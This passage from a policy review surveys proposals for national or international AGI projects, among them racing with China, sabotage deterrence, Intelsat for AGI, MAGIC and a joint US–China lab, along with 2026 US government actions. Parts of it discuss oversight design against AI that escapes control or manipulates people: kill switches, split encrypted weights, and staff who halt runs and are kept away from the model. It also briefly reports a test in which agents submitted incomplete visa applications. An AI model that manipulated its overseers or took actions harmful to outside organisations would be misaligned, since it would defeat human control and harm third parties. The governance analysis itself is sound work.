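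In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed funding a programme to race to AGI, which MeriTalk reports was the top recommendation of 32. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry's orders a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them before almost all others.

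The commission compared this to the Manhattan Project, but it didn't ask the companies to merge or the slower ones to stop. Several labs could have taken the money and raced each other faster. Following the recommendation would therefore have kept the competition that a single project is supposed to end, while signaling to China that the United States was making an all-out effort. Critics also complained that the commission gave little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

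### Security first

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, worked out in more detail what a national project would need. For *America's Superintelligence Project* they interviewed over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and lab researchers. They argue that the United States has no lead to protect until it secures its labs, because China can take whatever the labs discover.

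Their interviewees described one possible outcome, in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence and Chinese intelligence notices, steals what it needs, and then quietly sabotages the lab to slow it down. Chinese companies finish the work. The American lab would have sped up its rival, even though it might have been well ahead until the last few months.

Better guards and passwords wouldn't be enough to prevent this. American data centres contain Chinese-made components that could hide surveillance or sabotage equipment, and the most advanced chips come from Taiwan. The Harrises think moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Yet many people in Silicon Valley told them in early 2025 that AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. They concluded that the government might have to start building a secure data centre within months,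 before it was certain it needed one.

It is hard to check how bad the problem is. Many of the sources are anonymous, the Harrises blacked out parts of the published text, and lab employees who worry about security were probably the most willing to talk. But several cases of Chinese spying on American technology companies are public, so the general concern is reasonable even if the claim that every lab is compromised is too strong.

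The time needed to build a secure site also makes a failed attempt more likely. Rivals would learn about the project when Congress funded it, years before it was safe from them. Until then, it would have many of the same weaknesses as the labs it replaced and be a more obvious target. If Congress then lost interest, the United States would have alarmed China and gained little.

The Harrises also want the project to disrupt similar projects in other countries from the start, and they expect China to do the same to American labs.

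### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence would give other countries a strong reason to sabotage it. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

If China believed that an American project would build superintelligence, it would have reason to stop the project. The Americans could use the superintelligence to dominate China, or they could lose control of it, which might kill everyone. China could begin by spying, then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply and cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Building them in a remote desert wouldn't offer much protection, because satellites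 can easily see such large sites.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists and could keep the peace through mutual assured AI malfunction. They suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't kill many people, and agreeing in advance which actions would lead to which responses. They still want the United States to compete in AI, chips and drones, but not to seek a monopoly.

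Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats might not work. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a country trying to stop a rival's AI project would have to attack before the rival finished. It would need to know how close the rival was and be confident that the attack would work. Developers could spread training across many sites or make progress through better algorithms, which missiles can't destroy. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might also start a nuclear war.

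A rough calculation, which comes from neither side, shows how these doubts interact. Let q be China's estimate of the chance that the American project will succeed, s the chance that an attack would stop it, and L China's loss if it did succeed. An attack is worthwhile for China only if q × s × L exceeds the loss it expects from retaliation. Early on, q might be 0.1 and s 0.5, so an attack is worthwhile only if China expects retaliation to cause a loss of less than 5% of L. If q rises to 0.8 and s stays the same, the threshold rises to 40%. But if the Americans have protected the project by then and s has fallen to 0.1, the threshold is only 8%.

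The threat of bombing is weak at first, when the project looks unlikely to succeed, and may be weak again once the project is well protected. It is strongest if the project gets close to success before its defences are ready, which is quite possible if security takes years, as the Harrises estimate. Hidden cyberattacks, however, could be worthwhile from the beginning, because retaliation for them is milder or may not come at all.

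If the threat of sabotage works, a national project can't achieve what its founders want. If it doesn't reliably work, the United States might start the project anyway and China might still attack it. Partly successful sabotage could also be dangerous, because engineers would find it harder to tell whether an attack or misalignment was causing a model to misbehave.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts both assumptions and argues more generally that they make racing a mistake, for three reasons.

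A rational rival that expected to lose everything would consider going to war to stop the leader from finishing. A system powerful enough to defeat another country's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. If the project succeeded, whoever controlled it could overpower courts, legislatures and voters at home, so even a democracy that won the race could lose its democratic government.

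They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, like the one in Roussel and colleagues' model. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one it had a good chance of winning, and competes only because it fears that the other will. The solution is to show each government that the other is holding back, which is easier than changing what governments want but still requires a way to verify restraint.

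Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who hold the strongest version of the case for racing, that AI would give the winner a decisive military advantage. Someone who thinks AI will be militarily useful but not decisive can support a race without accepting that China would go to war over it. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can dismiss the danger of losing control. Officials who do expect a decisive advantage might still race, even though Katzke and Futerman show that they shouldn't on their own premises, because they haven't thought through what such an advantage implies for China.

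Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly warn that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They explain in more detail how a war might begin. Countries can count each other's missiles, but they can't easily measure each other's AI, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Each side might therefore think it was ahead and expect to win a confrontation. Or one side might fear that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so put AI in charge of some nuclear decisions or strike early, even if the fear was unjustified.

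Some experts doubt that the danger of war is so great. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead before it matters. If they are right, war is less likely, but the race is also less likely to produce the decisive advantage that was supposed to justify it.

### How China has responded so far

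Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." The Harrises wrote in 2025 that the race was already on. They cited Chinese plans to invest about $250 billion in AI infrastructure, adjusted for lower prices in China, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence strategy. They were probably referring to the Bank of China, which had just promised a trillion yuan of finance over five years to companies across the AI industry. Even on this scale, a bank lending to many companies is very different from a government merging them.

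China's response to American chip restrictions is the best evidence of how it reacts to American attempts to keep a lead. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In 2024 China set up a new state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. It also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and later several rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need. By 2025 Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying some of the weaker chips that the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

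Chinese developers also learned to train capable models with limited hardware. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests as the model OpenAI had released the previous autumn. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American export controls. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money, so the controls were still slowing his company.

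China has therefore invested in its own supply, much as Europe did in response to American launch conditions. It hasn't publicly merged its labs or announced a crash programme to build superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

This evidence is limited because export controls hurt Chinese companies directly, whereas a merger of American labs would mainly threaten them, and China might respond differently to a threat. Chinese leaders could also be running a secret project, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But American leaders overestimated Germany's progress during the Second World War, and OpenAI's founders seem to have overestimated Google's. If China isn't racing, an American crash programme to beat it could make it start. That would be the most damaging kind of failed attempt, because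 the new competitor would be a state.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the American government showed how it might treat a lab that refused to cooperate. The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

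In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic a few days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with links to hostile countries. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president order companies to put national defence work first. Dario Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

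Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, and OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while the case continued.

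The dispute was about how the military could use an existing model. The government never claimed to be choosing who should build AGI, and it never tested the Defense Production Act in court. But the case matters for a national project because the government punished a lab for setting limits that the lab considered necessary for safety. A government that picked a leader might choose the company that was easiest to work with, which could easily be a less careful one.

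The administration was working with Anthropic again by the autumn, when the company and five others signed the voluntary White House Accord.

### The Genesis Mission and the June orders

Several official programmes have names or slogans that suggest a single national project. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and compares the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

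*Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* (Collins, 2025) describes the Genesis Mission as a programme for using AI in scientific research. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers and scientific data in one system, train AI models for science on it, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. In December 2025 the department signed agreements to work on the mission with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Genesis doesn't merge these companies, stop them from competing or give anyone the task of building AGI. If a later government wanted to start such a project, the national laboratories could probably supply buildings, security staff and computing power.

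In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes its purpose as getting the best commercial and open-source AI to soldiers and intelligence officers more quickly. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt models from several vendors. Using several vendors works against a single project, but after the dispute with Anthropic, the government had an obvious reason not to depend on one supplier.

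An executive order on cybersecurity the same month commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* adds that the order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licences or approval for new models. Early access might help the government fix weaknesses in its own systems, but a lab can decline and can release the model whatever officials find.

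### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force sounds most like a superintelligence project, mainly because official vocabulary changed. Trump signed an order on 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so the Force's name doesn't mean that anyone has asked it to build AI far more capable than people.

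Trump created the Force on 4 October. In his announcement, reproduced by the conservative news site RedState (2026), he told it to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead. Jay Clayton, who was already director of national intelligence, heads it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He works with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's head of personnel, and all four report to the president and his chief of staff.

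The Force has 120 days to send Trump a report. If that period began with the announcement, the report would be due at the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will study risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as the dangers of regulating too much. It will also consider whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

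Clayton seems most interested in that last question. In October he said Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was an Anthropic test in which AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. He said that officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems, and that a company is responsible for whatever its AI does.

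The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating investigations and lawsuits that involve AI, and protecting American technology from misuse by foreign states and criminals. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met with six companies to set dates for auditors and internal controls under the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

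Neither task force trains models, owns chips or chooses a leading lab. Monitoring six companies is quite different from running a single project, though Clayton could recommend stronger measures in his report.

### Nationalising the labs

The day after Trump cut off Anthropic, Sam Altman wrote while answering questions on X that it had long seemed to him that it might be better if the government built AGI, but that this didn't look very likely on the current path. He didn't offer to hand over OpenAI. His remark is interesting mainly because he heads a leading lab, which two months later published principles that emphasised spreading the technology widely.

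Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership for a different reason in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly behind. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water or electricity.

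Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise two labs wouldn't create a single project. Google, Meta and SpaceX could keep developing AI, and the public labs would try to make AI more useful to people instead of trying to build AGI. The plan might even strengthen the remaining competitors. They would pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone who objected go elsewhere, so many of the best would probably move to the private labs. A government that nationalised two labs to end the race could end up owning their computers while their former staff worked for rivals.

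The condition also matters legally. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, which could mean hundreds of billions of dollars for OpenAI alone, though a bankrupt lab would cost much less.

| Route | What the government would get | Main obstacle |
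|---|---|---|
| Contracts and subsidies | Work on agreed terms | A company can refuse, and can keep competing for other customers |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | First claim on a company's products or services | The company keeps its ownership, and lawyers disagree about whether the law can force it to change a model |
| Compulsory purchase | Ownership of companies, chips or data centres | Congress would have to authorise it and pay for it |
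| Buying a failed company | Ownership at a low price | The company has to fail first |

None of these routes lets the government stop researchers from leaving. It could restrict what they reveal and perhaps where the most sensitive work takes place, but a national project would depend on persuading a few hundred people to join. Aschenbrenner expects patriotism and the importance of the work to persuade them. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt this, since people who distrusted its leaders left and started new labs.

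### Control by steps

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke instead predicted that the US government would probably gain control of the labs gradually rather than take ownership all at once. It would do so through contracts, security rules, limits on exports and investment, and supervision of their work. Each measure would address a particular problem, and together they might give officials much of the influence that ownership would.

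The events of 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. The government has sought early access to models, begun considering compulsory incident reports and set dates for outside audits, while leaving the companies privately owned. But it hasn't moved steadily towards more control. It cut the proposed access period from 90 days to 30 and, in the same order, ruled out licences. Senator Mark Warner complained that the administration was bringing back ideas it had dismantled in its first year.

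Gradual control is less likely to provoke China than a sudden merger, and officials can drop a measure that doesn't work. It also keeps rival labs in place in case the government misjudges one of them. Its main weakness is that it is slow. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, officials who needed 120 days to write a report might not decide how to respond before it ended.

Small steps could also lead to a single project without anyone openly proposing one. The government might give one lab the most sensitive contracts, then better security and first access to power and chips, until the others could no longer keep up. Congress might never vote on it. Representative Lori Trahan criticises the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a lasting strategy that Congress has authorised. A new president could abolish the Force with a signature, but would find it much harder to rebuild several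 competing labs after one had absorbed their staff and chips.

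## Designs for a single project that others could trust

If the US government drifted into a single project, the project would have whatever safeguards officials happened to add along the way. Several researchers have tried to design the safeguards in advance. Much of their work addresses the problem that whoever physically holds the project can decide to keep it.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed international design is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill set out for Forethought in January 2026. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers a commercial precedent to the Manhattan Project, which was military, or CERN, which is scientific, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business.

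The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others could be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. China could become an ordinary member, as could any other country or very large company.

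Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times the compute of GPT-4, without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing labs, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner as a result, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop and start development when it needed to. He also thinks governments would have to begin fairly soon, since on current trends the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

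The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Ordinary members could buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had verifiably stayed below the training limit and hadn't attacked a member. Votes would follow ownership, except that companies would get none, so the United States could settle most questions alone. MacAskill concedes this is unjust to most of the world's population, but he doubts the United States would accept less.

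A country could be in good standing without joining the project. It would receive a share of the profits, and it could buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that are neither members nor in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These terms are good for a small country, which could never have afforded the training run it gives up. China gives up much more, and its share would be a little under 1% of the project, because half of the 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population. The promise about sovereignty would matter more to Beijing than its share, but the members could break it.

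### Who could release the weights

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Releasing a model's weights counts as a major decision because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Suppose the United States wants to release a model. It has 52% of the votes and needs another 14.7 points. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so if even one refuses, the United States needs votes from ordinary members. Two-thirds of the nine founders must also agree, which means at least five besides the United States. Any four founders can therefore block the release, however the ordinary members vote. The United States can block a release alone, because everyone else has only 48% of the votes.

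MacAskill's draft treaty is weaker than his summary of the plan. Both require a two-thirds vote to release the weights, but the draft omits the requirement that the founders agree, perhaps by mistake. Without it, the other eight founders would need another 18.4 points to block a release, and there might not be enough other votes. Companies can't vote, and non-members in good standing get a share of the profits but no influence. If non-members held the full 10% and companies bought 12 of the 23 points for sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the American 52 would be exactly two-thirds of them. Unless the treaty counted non-voting shares in the total, the United States could then release the weights without any other member's vote. Restoring the requirement that the founders agree would fix this.

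Encryption might restore the founders' veto in practice. MacAskill suggests giving each founder a part of the encrypted weights, so that at least six of the nine must cooperate before anyone can read them. One method is Shamir's secret sharing. The project sets the encryption key as the height at which a random curve (a polynomial of degree five) crosses the vertical axis, then gives each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key, but five learn nothing about the key because every possible value still fits their points.

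The list of major decisions has a more serious gap. It includes deploying a model, choosing the lab and setting the values the AI should follow, but not starting a larger training run. The United States could approve such a run alone unless the project's scaling policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, forbade it. If researchers can't reliably control the next model, training it could be the project's most dangerous decision.

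### If the United States seized the data centres

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI.

The other founders would have two immediate defences. Each government's leaders could use kill switches to disable the data centres, and they could refuse to help decrypt the weights. If both defences worked, the Americans would be unable to use the chips or the weights they had captured.

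Both could fail because of timing. Chips normally need decrypted weights to run a model, so a data centre in use contains a usable copy, which the government could save before the seizure. It could also disconnect the switches first, since its own citizens would probably run the buildings. The lab would probably be American too, and its researchers would know how to train the model again. The other founders would still have the data centres outside the United States and could stop selling it the machines for making chips. That would hurt it badly over several years, but a country that already had AGI might not need that long.

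The defences are therefore much stronger before the project succeeds, when the United States still needs its partners' chips and money. A government could also use its switch by mistake, under pressure or because of a hack. If each of the nine governments had a 1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one did would be about 9% a year. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with every government that has a switch. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce this risk, but it would give the United States more time to cut the connection.

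MacAskill suspects that the Americans would reject the switches anyway. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his note, he offers a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If ownership followed investment, the eight founders other than the United States would together own about 22% of the chips and could destroy only that share of the project's computing power.

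He expects many of the details of his design to be wrong, doesn't plan to continue the work, and worries that the project would be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private labs. He has also become less sure that any international project is desirable. He now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone might be relatively muted, and that companies might solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right about both, racing is less dangerous and a monopoly would bring fewer benefits.

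A commenter on the EA Forum post of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* had a different objection: a project with many member states would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. The encryption meant to prevent this protects only the weights, so scientists from nine countries would still learn how to build the next model.

### Safety rules inside a national project

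MacAskill is mostly concerned with which countries control the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, looks at what would happen inside a project that the US government ran alone. She suggests how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI.

Leaders might hear about a danger too late, so technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model's effective compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, an American intelligence channel that in its first year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Employees who thought a decision was unsafe could challenge it anonymously through a representative, and a panel would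 have to resolve the dispute.

Any technical employee could also halt a training run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line. A designated colleague would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior staff. A saboteur could also halt a run, but would need senior support to keep it stopped for more than about an hour.

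A civilian board of technical experts would guard against the temptation to continue on weak evidence. Congress would give the board legal power to refuse approval, and a supermajority would have to approve each of four steps: starting pre-training, starting later training, using the model inside the project, and giving the model access to more systems or data. Before each step, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. American nuclear regulators similarly expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

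Several other teams would check the developers' judgement:

- Auditors would look for broken rules and for weaknesses in the safety methods themselves.
- A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step, so that people who wanted to continue didn't produce the estimate.
- An intelligence division would track China's progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or a coup by insiders. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
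- A group at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify a treaty, so that the government could switch from racing to negotiating.

The board would also limit how much AI researchers could speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a thirtyfold acceleration could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review.

Her strictest rule may be impossible to satisfy. She doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A project founded to beat China would then have to stop, possibly for years, on a board's orders. The president would probably nominate that board. Congress could require Senate confirmation and limit the seats each party holds, as it does for the board that oversees nuclear weapons plants, but Congress would be under the same pressure to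 win.

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves power concentration mostly outside her scope. Her plan for responding to a coup relies on emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which would be little use if the president and the military were behind it.

One of her rules also conflicts with MacAskill's design. She wants the data centres to have no connection to outside networks, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device. The president would have to order someone inside to shut them down. A foreign government with a kill switch would need either its own people inside the data centres or a line into them that attackers could try to use.

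### One project for pre-training only

A single project would have less power if it did less of the work. One organisation could do all the pre-training, test the models for catastrophic risks and train AI agents to help with its own research. The law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would then compete to adapt the models, build products and sell access.

The public could still choose between suppliers. The companies couldn't race each other in pre-training, because only the project would be allowed to increase the compute it used.

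But the boundary has become harder to draw. Since late 2024, much of the labs' progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after pre-training and learns from the results. Companies that couldn't compete on pre-training could compete on reinforcement learning instead. Regulators could move that into the project too, but each added stage would give the project more of the power the plan was meant to take away.

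The companies would also need access to the models. If each company received the weights, thieves would have several more places to steal them from. If the project ran the models for the companies, it could watch what each company did with them and cut off any company it disliked.

The research agents are the biggest difficulty, because they are the systems most likely to drive an intelligence explosion and the project would keep them. A ban on selling products wouldn't stop the project's leaders from secretly using the agents to build more powerful AI, so inspectors would have to know at all times what the project's chips were doing.

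### A joint American and Chinese lab

All the designs so far leave the United States in charge, which gives China a reason to compete. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build AI together.

They don't think either country would agree to give up advanced AI. A government that scraps missiles can spend the money on schools, but one that gives up AI also loses the medicines and economic growth it might have brought. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country can let the other catch up immediately. However, either country could share a mediocre model and secretly keep a better one.

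Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint lab the best in the world. A leading lab from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into an "OpenSeek" that offered the highest pay and received both governments' AI investment. While it stayed ahead of every other lab, each government would know that its rival had nothing better. The lab would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The countries would also split the chips for running models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times fewer chips could run proportionally fewer copies of the model.

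Both countries would receive each new model at the same time, whereas the Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium before the Americans gave up their bombs. The United States would still have to concede much of its advantage in chips early on.

The answer to secret models is incomplete, however, because a secret lab could take the joint lab's latest model, which its government would already have, and train it further. Even a modest effort might produce a better model than the shared one. How much better would depend mainly on the secret lab's computing power, so the two governments would still have to inspect each other's chips. Splitting the chips equally could make inspection harder, since each country would have a very large stock and many of the chips that run models can also train them.

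Inspecting chips is at least more practical than searching for a hidden piece of software. But if the two countries could verify how each used its chips, they could also enforce an agreement to slow down without merging their labs. The joint lab would give them another reason to keep such an agreement, because both would benefit from advanced AI.

### MAGIC and the "CERN for AI"

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have the most complete monopoly of these designs. The proposal would limit everyone else to 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Narrow systems for purposes such as medical imaging or fraud detection would still be legal.

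Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to move slowly. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and control. It would build a stronger model only after showing that the current one was safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries from specialised AI, which cost almost nothing to share.

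They suggest putting the project somewhere like Singapore, which is stable, technically advanced and on good terms with both the United States and China. A small host would find it harder than a superpower to dominate the world with a stolen AGI, since other countries could cut off its chips, but it would also find it harder to defend the building. Miotti wants MAGIC to help prevent illegal AI development elsewhere, so the organisation with the only advanced AI would also help decide who was breaking the rules.

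Secrecy is another weak point. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But the project kept its secret only from the public, not from the Soviet Union. They acknowledge that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As a compromise, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. This network would be harder to secure than a single organisation.

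People use the name "CERN for AI" for several much less restrictive ideas. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted a well-funded international collaboration on basic research that shared its results globally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most advanced models, from a "CERN for AI for Good", which would work on problems such as clean energy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an AI Safety Project that would have plenty of computing power and study leading companies' models with the companies' agreement. None of these requires a monopoly, and only the frontier version would compete directly with the labs.

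Europe is now trying something similar. On 2 December 2026, seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing power and private investment. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. One aim is to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers.

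EFAI is much too small to lead AI development. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the governments are considering giving it 100 million hours of chip time a year, which is about what 11,400 chips would provide running nonstop. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 150 times that many H100s. EFAI plans to study subjects like models of the physical world and tools for scientific research, so it resembles Marcus's proposal more than MAGIC.

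Still, its founders aren't offering to leave frontier AI development to anyone else, and countries that share a laboratory can use it to compete with everyone outside. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, speaking at the same Paris summit about Europe's wider AI effort, said "we can win this race and we want to win this race".

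### Comparing the designs

| Design | Monopoly | Protection against the host | Gain for outsiders who don't race | Competence and speed | What remains if it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, among members | Split weights, kill switches, half the chips abroad | Profits, access and trade | An existing lab with much larger training runs | Several countries with chips and expertise |
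| US project with safety features | Yes, within the US | A board and auditors, all American | None guaranteed | One chain of command, probably long pauses | Private labs that have lost staff and chips |
| Pre-training project | Of pre-training only | Legal limits on what it does | A choice of suppliers | One approach to pre-training, competing products | Companies with customers but little pre-training experience |
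| Joint US–China lab | No | Each country has its own copy | None specified for third countries | Excellent staff under two governments | Two rivals at about the same level |
| MAGIC | Yes, worldwide | A neutral host and strict security | Little unless they join | Slow on purpose | National limits on training, if governments keep them |
| CERN-style safety lab | No | Little worth seizing | Published research | Depends on access to companies' models | The existing labs, much as before |

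The joint lab best protects states against capture of the project by one of them, because a government that seized the building would gain little if its rival already had the same model. It does not protect citizens whose own government misuses its copy. MacAskill's defences cover more countries but probably fail late in the project, when the temptation is greatest. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could restrain a careless project, but it could not stop a government that ignores the law.

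MacAskill's design offers outsiders the most, though mainly to countries that weren't going to race anyway. MAGIC relies more on threats, since states that refuse to join lose access to advanced chips. That might work on a country that needs imported chips, but China's response to American export controls suggests China would spend heavily on making its own.

MacAskill's project would probably be the fastest, because it would hire an existing lab and let one country make routine decisions. The joint lab could run into arguments like those that delayed Symphonie, with each government watching for signs that the other was getting more. MAGIC deliberately gives up speed, which is sensible only if its ban holds, because otherwise the most careful project would fall behind someone who ignored the rules.

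Measures that stop one country from capturing the project can make a collapse worse. Spreading chips, money and expertise among nine countries makes it harder for one of them to take everything. But if the treaty broke down, America's partners would have large data centres, experienced staff and good reason not to trust Washington. Some would probably start their own projects, as Britain did in 1947. Concentrating everything in one country would leave fewer new rivals after a collapse, but it would make capture much easier.

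If the joint lab collapsed, the result could be even worse. The United States and China would resume the race with the same AI model and similar numbers of chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, competition between bitter rivals is most dangerous when the two best teams are evenly matched.

MAGIC's limit on training wouldn't depend on its lab, because cloud companies and governments would enforce it. Governments could close the lab if someone captured or mismanaged it and still keep everyone else below the limit. MAGIC's supporters could emphasize this advantage more. In MacAskill's plan, the project itself sets the threshold and approves large training runs, so if it collapsed, nobody would have clear authority to stop the next large run.

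## Coordination among several labs as an alternative

Governments might be able to adopt MAGIC's limit on training without creating its single lab. Several companies would stay in business, let outsiders check their work and agree on a pace that none of them would choose alone. Nobody would have to pick a leader, but competitors would have to make an agreement and keep it, and American law may forbid the agreements that would help most.

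### Companies that anyone can own

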